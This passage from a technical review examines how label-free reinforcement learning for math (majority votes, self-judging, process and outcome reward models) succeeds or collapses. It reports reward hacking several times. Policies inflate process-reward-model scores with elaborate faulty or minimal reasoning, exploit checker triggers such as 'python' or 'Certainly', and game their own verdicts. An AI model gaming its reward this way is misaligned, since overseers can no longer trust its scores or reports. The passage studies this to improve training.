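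He et al. think that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. Shafayat et al. suggest that the changes stay small because the samples soon agree on every problem in a small set, so the advantages fall to zero and learning stops. With a large set, the samples still disagree on some problems, so training keeps pushing them towards a shared answer.

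The threshold between 128 and 512 probably does not hold for every model. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,024 mathematics problems with a majority vote, and the model's performance remained stable.

A stable run can still reinforce wrong answers. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the policy trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps of training, none of the votes matched the answer key, yet the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The policy can't have learned the right answers to the training problems from these rewards. Better formatting is a likely source of the gain, given what Xin and colleagues achieved by rewarding format alone, but this experiment had no format-only control.

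He and colleagues instead suggest that greater confidence carries over to other problems and helps wherever the policy's preferred answer is right. They trained a separate copy of the policy on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, training only made the policy more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

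They then trained on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. The policy began to solve two problems it had not trained on, but these were the same two whose answers training had corrected in the first experiment. The policy's most confident solutions to both were already mostly right, so these problems were unusually easy to fix and are weak evidence of how often such training helps on others.

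The results support training on small sets of unlabelled test problems, as TTRL does. Training on the 40 problems in AMC 2023 improved accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 without a collapse.

### Collapse depends on the starting model

Majority-vote training keeps working much longer with some models than with others. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B had almost stopped agreeing with the answer key by step 40, and those for Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has had additional training on worked reasoning, more than 80 percent of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

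One proposal is to use the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from gold-label training. The "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards agree with the answer key, which in practice means that nearly all samples share the same wrong answers. Under settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models, and the models that collapsed later gained more from gold labels. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training.

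He and colleagues say that the test needs no ground-truth answers, but their definition requires comparing the rewards with an answer key. Without a key, a developer would need another sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

The differences between Qwen and Llama models can change with further training. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model, which it had not done after fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain. The worked solutions had all passed a check for correct final answers, so this method of making self-rewarding more robust relied on ground truth at an earlier stage.

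### Self-judging when checking is easy

He and colleagues had more success with self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 76 from 4, 6 and 25 as (25 − 6) × 4. A solver has to search for this expression but can check it with only two operations.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The policy wrote an expression and then answered a second prompt asking whether it was correct, and this verdict was the reward. The second prompt listed the checks to make, including whether the expression used each given number exactly once and whether it equalled the target. Both models became more accurate than they did with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit its own judgements.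 Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50 percent, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

Accuracy above 50 percent is weak evidence that the verdicts were useful, because by the end, approving every expression from the 1.7-billion-parameter base model would have been right somewhat under 60 percent of the time. The steady rise in correct expressions is better evidence.

The base model learned with only one of the two prompt wordings tested. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, and its share of correct expressions rose from more than 60 percent to over 80 percent.

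He and colleagues classify this reward as external because checking an expression is easier than finding one. They contrast it with "intrinsic" rewards, which come from a policy's confidence or the agreement among its samples. However, the policy judges its own expressions, so the reward is a form of self-rewarding if rewards are classified by which model produces the score. This affects how well the result supports their argument for external rewards, which is that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the policy changes. A program that evaluated the expression would also stay equally reliable, but here the policy did the checking, and the dip around step 200 indicates that its reliability changed during training.

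The result may not carry over to problems that are hard to check. Verifying that the answer to an AIME problem is 204 usually means solving the problem again, with the same risk of misreading it. Some other mathematical tasks are easy to check, as Countdown is. For example, one can test a proposed antiderivative numerically without knowing how to find it. Most competition problems have no such shortcut, and on those problems the judge-based reward that Tan and colleagues tried made the policy less accurate.

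### Over-optimising a trained reward model

A separately trained scorer can also fail, even if its parameters never change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using general instructions rather than mathematics. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a policy against one of them while tracking the large model's scores for the policy's outputs.

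The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in the large model's score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The term with $\alpha$ represents the initial gain, and the term with $\beta$ the growing cost of the small model's errors. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$N$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-$N$ reaches its peak at $d = 2$. The KL divergence is then 4, and since best-of-$N$ has a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, this corresponds to about 148 samples. At $d = 4$ the gain has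 disappeared.

Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean pattern for it, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they gave no explicit law. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred.

The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, as Prasad and colleagues did with pairs built from votes.

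### Trained scorers as rewards in mathematics

The clearest mathematical example of this problem involves process reward models (PRMs). In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with a PRM as the only source of reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute about 43 percent of the increase to style. With one PRM, the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With another, it wrote very little, which left few steps to mark as wrong. A model this small would probably have solved few AIME problems under any reward, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily scores can be inflated than of how much ability a policy loses. DeepSeek cited the risk of reward hacking when it decided against using neural reward models to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

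Such errors are present in a scorer before any policy trains against it. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) report that during a test-time search, a PRM scored a step 0.973 even though it required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They suggest that the PRM learned to reward certain phrases and styles, whether or not the logic was sound, because these had often accompanied high labels in its training data.

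There is less evidence on ORMs. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that training on an ORM's rewards gave about the same results as rewarding correct answers, while a PRM led the policy to add many correct but unnecessary steps. But that study had an answer key, so it doesn't show how long a policy could safely train on an ORM without one.

A strong external judge can work well on unlabelled problems. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a judge model whether each solution was correct and based the reward on the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

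$$r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's preference, and rewards below a threshold become zero. With a strong judge, the policies did about as well as with gold labels, and they improved as the number of unlabelled problems grew. Combining the judge's scores with gold labels on a smaller set of problems produced the best results and made training more stable. The policies had at most 6.7 billion parameters, and one of the judges, Qwen3-8B, was larger than any of them. A stronger policy might find more of the judge's mistakes.

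### Fixed errors and moving errors

A frozen scorer gives the same solution the same score throughout training. If it overrates some kind of wrong solution, the policy may gradually learn to write more solutions of that kind. With a self-scorer, the score for the same solution can also change during training. For example, an answer of 0 that earned nothing at the start earns the full reward once the other sampled answers are also 0.

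Shafayat and colleagues tested how much it matters that the votes come from a changing policy by training instead on fixed labels, the majority answers of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These labels contained the model's own mistakes, but training was much more stable than with the changing policy's votes, and accuracy was comparable to what those votes had achieved. With fixed labels, a model that answers 0 to every problem is rewarded only on problems whose label is 0.

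Policies can tolerate many wrong labels when the labels stay fixed during training. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels in a set of 2,048 problems with the policy's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong, whereas Llama models got worse once half were wrong. However, a general-purpose Qwen model trained with majority voting collapsed on science questions. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because at least 30 percent of the labels in the fixed set were still correct.

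Updating the votes can help, because a policy that improves can correct some of its earlier labels. He and colleagues report that after TTRL on a small set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 68.1 percent of the time with a single attempt. A majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model was right on only 50.8 percent of the problems. A policy that had only learned to repeat its original majority answers could not have done so much better. The teacher in *Co-rewarding*, whose weights slowly follow the policy's, is a compromise between fixed labels and fully updated ones.

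A penalty on KL divergence from the original policy is the usual protection against reward hacking. It delayed the majority-vote collapse by only about 40 steps, and He and colleagues argue that a method designed for fixed rewards can't stabilise rewards that change with the policy. Changing rewards may not be the whole reason, because Gao and colleagues found that even with a frozen reward model, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the initial policy.

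Stopping training early is effective if one knows when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their answers to monitor accuracy. Accuracy on this set peaked close to when it peaked on all their other tests. They also delayed reward hacking without using any answers, by training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities. Over three passes through this easier set, accuracy reached about the same level as with gold-label training on all the problems.

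## Why some scoring errors cancel and others accumulate

Training on majority votes can help for a while even though the votes are often wrong, and two theories explain why. He et al. follow the policy's answers to a single problem and conclude that training makes the most common answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies the update from a whole batch of problems and concludes that wrong votes on different problems can cancel out.

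### How the answers to one problem converge

He and colleagues start from an objective that rewards the policy and penalises its KL divergence from $\pi_k$, the policy at the start of step $k$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The formula behind LaSeR, with $\pi_k$ as the reference model, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

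With an agreement reward, $r$ is 1 for solutions that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If $p$ is the total probability of the solutions with the majority answer, its new value is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.40$, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. A second full update raises the probability to 0.83 and a third to 0.93. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so these numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

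If the majority answer never changes, $p$ approaches 1. The probability of every solution with that answer grows by the same factor, so a sound derivation doesn't become more likely relative to a faulty one with the same answer. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards.

The result depends on measuring the penalty from the current policy at every step. If the penalty were always measured from the original policy, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64. The choice of policy makes little difference when the penalty is weak, because at $\beta = 0.1$ that optimum is already above 0.9999.

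### Do the assumptions suffice?

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that its probability rises at every step. These assumptions don't guarantee that the probability approaches 1, because real updates are partial and an increasing sequence can level off below 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575, ..., which halves its distance to 0.60 at each step, satisfies both assumptions but never passes 0.60.

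The proof in the paper's appendix uses the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min} > 0$ of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$. This rules out the counterexample, in which the steps shrink towards zero while $p^*$ remains about 0.2 above $p$.

The proof also contains an error, though one can repair it. With $a = e^{1/\beta}$ and $\eta_k$ as the fraction covered at step $k$, the probability outside the majority answer changes as follows:

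$$1-p_{k+1} = (1-p_k)\left[1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(a-1)p_k}{1+(a-1)p_k}\right]$$

He and colleagues claim that the bracket is at most $1 - \eta_{\min}(a-1)/a$. But the fraction inside the bracket reaches $(a-1)/a$ only when $p_k = 1$, so before then the bracket can exceed this bound. Since $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, a valid bound is

$$1-p_k \le (1-p_0)\left[1-\eta_{\min}\,\frac{(a-1)p_0}{1+(a-1)p_0}\right]^k$$

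The policy still converges on the majority answer, but the theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to full updates near the end. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the first one in the example raises the probability from 0.40 to only 0.42.

The assumption of a stable majority is harder to defend. He et al. tested it on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. On each problem, the leading answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7 and 15 percent to over 98 percent after 50 steps. But their main experiments used only eight samples per problem, so the vote may not pick the policy's most probable answer. If a policy gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, a vote among eight samples, with ties broken at random, picks the less probable answer 29 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote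 Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* treats this sampling error as separate from the error that occurs when the policy's most probable answer is wrong.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, average over this randomness. They consider a problem with one correct and one wrong answer, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct one. For votes among three samples, their equation simplifies to

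$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The right-hand side is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Unlucky votes therefore slow the convergence but don't change its average direction. On real problems the wrong samples may be spread over many answers, and the correct answer can then lead with far less than half of the probability.

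### Effects between problems

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a label-free method called Canon turned some wrong majorities into right ones, which could not happen if training only sharpened each problem's answers. The answers did become more concentrated, with the average vote share on AMC rising from 0.68 to 0.81. But majority-vote accuracy also rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard benchmarks, and on each of them more majorities changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On AIME 2025, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by 16.7 points, or five problems. Canon is not the training procedure in the theorem, so these results are only indirect evidence against the theory.

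Training can also do more harm than the theorem predicts. He et al. collected votes once for 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. The agreement reward reached its maximum, as predicted, but accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero. The theorem does not account for this fall because it applies only to the problem that the policy trains on.

### How errors add up in a batch

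A training step computes a gradient for each problem in the batch and adds them. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the sum for $B$ problems under gold labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum under majority votes. If the majority answer to a problem is correct, its gradient is the same in both sums, so they differ only because of problems with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into two parts:

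$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R = \frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

The shrinkage $\kappa$ is the share of the gold update that is missing from the vote-based update, and it has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the gold update, and its relative length $R$ is the misdirection.

Misdirection depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. For $m$ problems with wrong majorities, let $e_i$ be the part of each gradient error at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The error coherence is

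$$\rho_e = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j} e_i\cdot e_j}{(m-1)\sum_i \|e_i\|^2}$$

If all the errors have the same length, this is their average pairwise cosine. Incoherent errors, with $\rho_e = 0$, add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Coherent errors eventually grow in proportion to their number. The gold gradients have a coherence $\rho_g$ of their own. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the problems has a wrong majority, Wilson and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives

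$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical (root-mean-square) lengths of the errors and the gold gradients. Suppose that 30 percent of the majorities are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.01$. The misdirection is then:

| Errors | Batch of 256 | Batch of 4,096 | Limit for large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent, $\rho_e = 0$ | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
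| Coherent, $\rho_e = 0.04$ | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With no shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.29 turns the update by 16 degrees, and one of 0.60 turns it by 31 degrees. Increasing the batch size removes the incoherent errors but leaves the coherent ones, so the misdirection approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

When fewer than half the labels are wrong, incoherent errors shrink the average update without changing its direction. Wilson and colleagues say that these errors vanish "however often the labels are wrong", but the shrinkage remains. If each gold reward $r$ is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term, so the average update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gold update. This factor is 0.4 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and zero when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.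 Above 0.5 it is negative, so the update reverses.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same dependence when the false acceptance rate $f_a$ and the false rejection rate $f_r$ differ. The policy learns if $J = 1 - f_a - f_r$ is positive and unlearns if it is negative.

### Measured agreement between votes and gold labels

To compare rewards on the same solutions, Wilson and colleagues computed each solution's gradient once, compressed it to 65,536 numbers and then weighted it by each reward. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different problems. The researchers therefore divided the problems into halves $A$ and $B$ and calculated a corrected cosine:

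$$c_\infty = \frac{\cos(G^A_{\text{vote}}, G^B_{\text{gold}})}{\sqrt{\cos(G^A_{\text{gold}}, G^B_{\text{gold}})\,\cos(G^A_{\text{vote}}, G^B_{\text{vote}})}}$$

This estimates how closely the two updates would agree in a very large batch. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The table shows results for the five models before training.

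| Policy | Problems | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |

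The vote errors on different problems had almost no direction in common. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between them was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The average cosine between gold gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on the others.

In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems for which the model sampled both correct and incorrect answers and the majority answer was wrong. Updating on the majority vote still raised the expected accuracy on 82 percent of them, almost entirely because of the gradients from other problems.

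Most rewards can also be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a TTRL run in which 37 percent of the majority answers and 92 percent of the rewards were correct at the start. Most wrong solutions did not match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward.

The measurements exclude problems on which the policy's samples were all right or all wrong, because the gold gradient is then zero. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removes 92 of 256 problems. With them included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes on the hardest problems therefore add a lot of noise at this batch size.

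Votes and gold labels may also agree partly because both reward readable answers. Solutions without a readable final answer earn nothing under either reward, and at the start a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions had none. During the first eight steps with gold labels, the readable share rose from 67 to 84 percent, while the share of problems with a correct majority hardly changed. In the vote run, the coherence of the gold gradients was much lower at step 10 than at the start or at step 20. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for this dip, but it came when the readable share was near its peak, which would make sense if much of the shared direction were a push towards readable answers. A format-only reward like that of Xin and colleagues could test this, but the experiments do not include one.

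### Random errors, shared errors and a reward model

Wilson and colleagues then compared rewards with different kinds of errors on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base solutions. One control flipped gold rewards at random. Another flipped about the same number by a shared rule that rejected the longest correct solutions and accepted the shortest wrong ones. Coherence is given in thousandths. The last four rewards are continuous scores, so they have no error rate.

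| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error coherence | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 0.2 | 1.036 |
| Shared-rule flips | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.773 |
| Shared-rule flips | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.287 |
| Shared-rule flips | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Answer of a random sample | 18.9% | 6.3 | 0.961 |
| Answer with most self-certainty | 23.3% | 1.6 | 0.975 |
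| Reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 41.6 | 0.969 |
| Self-certainty | – | 48.5 | 0.902 |
| Solution length | – | 14.2 | −0.415 |

With 20 percent of the rewards wrong, random flips left the direction of the update unchanged, while shared-rule flips reduced its cosine with the gold update to 0.287. With 31 percent wrong, shared-rule flips made that cosine slightly negative.

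The reward model was GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a general preference model with 3 billion parameters. Its corrected cosine of 0.982 (95% interval 0.974 to 0.991) corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Wilson and colleagues attribute this angle to preferences that the model applies to every problem, such as one for confident responses. If the model overrates confident wrong solutions in both algebra and geometry, both errors push the policy towards sounding confident, and a larger batch doesn't remove that push.

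The gap is small, though. The reward model's update was closer to gold than the confidence rewards' updates were, and its interval slightly overlaps the majority vote's (0.989 to 1.006). The result shows a shared error in this reward model, but not that it would be a bad source of rewards.

Coherence alone doesn't predict the damage either. The reward model's errors were the most coherent in the table, while rewarding length produced an update that pointed away from gold even though its errors were less coherent. The size of the errors also matters (Proposition 2). Much of the reward model's shared error may also have been along the gold direction, where it would change the size of the update but not its direction.

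These results concern training and can't explain why the reward model performs poorly in LatentSeek. LatentSeek searches for each problem's solution separately, so opposite scoring errors on different problems can't cancel out.

### Errors that grow during training

Wilson and colleagues measured the reward model's update only before training and did not train a policy on its scores. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies on decimal arithmetic using a checker with planted errors. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning, while shared false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted every solution that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with an accurate checker. The policy had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. With "Certainly"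 as the trigger, accuracy levelled off higher, at 64.3 percent, because the policy could add this word to a correct solution.

The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Results were worse when it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer than when it accepted those on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

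A gradient measured before training can miss this kind of damage. A trigger that appears in few solutions adds little to the first update, but if the policy learns to use it, the same error soon occurs on most problems. However, rare triggers that usually accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear, because the accurate part of the reward discouraged them.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the questions had flipped rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Wrong answer keys also reduce performance. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that some earlier datasets with supposedly all-wrong labels contained correct ones. With labels that were really wrong, the policy did 8 to 10 percent worse than with clean labels.

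### Why gold-label training still ends ahead

The two theories fit different training conditions. When He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, all of the update came from that problem, and its leading answer took over. In batches of eight, a problem's own gradient caused 3 to 10 percent of the change in its output for the Qwen3 models and 30 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Wilson and colleagues trained on 256 problems per step for 26 steps, which covered less than a quarter of the 29,000 available problems, so a wrong vote on any one problem had little chance to reinforce itself.

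TTRL trains on the same problems repeatedly, so the problem-by-problem theory should fit it better. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that TTRL's reward is reliable for a problem only while the correct answer holds the majority. The paper's remedy therefore monitors each problem separately, tracking the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer changes.

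Even with large and varied batches, the agreement between votes and gold labels is local, meaning that it holds for one update from a given policy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same problems in the same order. On MATH-500, which was not part of the training data apart from a few overlapping problems, the accuracies after 20 steps were:

| | Before training | Votes | Gold labels |
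|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 64 samples | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain for a single sample | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |

Training on majority votes gave nine-tenths of the gain from gold labels in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. This is largely what sharpening predicts, since the policy learned to give its majority answer more often. But training on votes also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one by step 20, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Of 68 problems with a correct majority answer at the start, 3 changed to a wrong one.

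Small errors that persist from step to step may account for some of the gap. Between steps 3 and 11, vote errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. A larger batch may not help much. With the batch doubled to 512 problems, votes were still 3.7 points behind gold labels on difficult problems after 10 steps, though this difference was within the margin of error.

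The collapse in longer runs, where policies give the same final answer to every problem, seems to happen because scoring errors start to push the policy in the same direction. When the policy answers 0 to many problems, each vote for 0 strengthens its tendency to answer 0. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to test this explanation.

Using fixed votes would avoid that feedback, but at step 20 votes from the original model delivered only 63 percent of the gold update, compared with 98 percent for the current policy's votes. The two sets of votes were nearly equally accurate, with 33 and 35 percent of majorities correct, respectively. The more stable training in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments suggests that fixed votes may still be preferable for long training runs.

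### An ORM under distribution shift

The formula that He and colleagues give for the best policy works with any reward, including an ORM's score $s$. After $k$ full updates, each solution's probability is proportional to its initial probability times $e^{ks/\beta}$. The policy therefore converges on the solutions the ORM rates highest, rather than on the initial majority answer. So an ORM can correct a wrong majority answer, but it can also make a rare mistake dominant.

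Suppose correct solutions have probability 0.40 and score 0.8, while a rare kind of wrong solution has probability 0.01 and score 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the ratio of the wrong solutions' probability to the correct solutions' probability by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, so after 37 updates the wrong solutions are more likely than the correct ones. A majority vote would almost never reward such a rare answer.

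According to the batch theory, the damage depends on whether distribution shift causes the same error on many problems. Scattered misjudgements would mostly shrink the update. But a policy that develops a new style tends to use it on every problem, so an ORM that overrates the style would make the same error across many problems. Telling the two cases apart would require checking whether the ORM's wrong ratings share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, since the ORM's accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

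### A misconception shared across problems

Suppose a policy treats a 20 percent rise followed by a 20 percent fall as returning a price to where it started, when the price actually ends 4 percent lower. The problem-by-problem theory predicts that voting will reinforce whichever answer gets the most votes on each problem, right or wrong. The batch theory predicts that the error will also spread to related problems that the policy used to get right, because the wrong votes all reinforce the same faulty step.

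Such errors can do harm even when they are uncommon. With the same batch of 256, errors on 10 percent of the problems with a coherence of 0.5 would produce a misdirection of 0.61, slightly more than the 0.58 from errors on 30 percent with a coherence of 0.04. Neither group has tested this case, but one could do so by training a policy with voting on percentage problems and then testing it on similar problems where the correct answer initially had the most votes.

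An outside scorer helps only if it doesn't share the misconception. In *Co-RL*, two models train at the same time, and each receives its rewards from the other's majority vote. In the simplified case with two possible answers and equal learning rates, both models converge on the correct answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add to more than 1. Starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are enough, but two models that start at 0.3 converge on the wrong answer.

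When the two models come from different families, one can correct the other on more problems. Yang, Bian and colleagues found that exactly one model was right on 29 to 31 percent of problems for such pairs, compared with 19 to 25 percent for pairs of identical models. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained each other, both scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than when each trained on its own votes.

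An ORM trained with an answer key could help in the same way, because wrong answers caused by the misconception would have been labeled wrong in its training data. This works only if the misconception leads to a wrong answer on some of the training problems.

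## Whether a scorer tested on known answers can be trusted on unknown ones

Researchers train and test an ORM on problems with known answers. Developers need it most on problems without known answers, where nobody can count its mistakes. The same is true of a policy that scores itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this difficulty for AI systems that do safety research, where people have to predict performance on hard-to-supervise tasks from performance on other tasks because nobody can evaluate it directly.

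On harder problems, a solution that a scorer accepts is less likely to be correct, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. The judge in the earlier example misjudged a tenth of correct solutions and a tenth of incorrect ones. If only 5 percent of all solutions are correct instead of 90 percent, the share of its accepted solutions that are correct falls from 98.8 to 32 percent. The error rates may also get worse. To measure this, researchers withhold the answers to some problems during training and use them only for grading.

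### Strong models with weak supervisors

An early experiment of this kind put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, served as the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

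$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much poorer for training a ChatGPT reward model, the task tested that is closest to scoring solutions.

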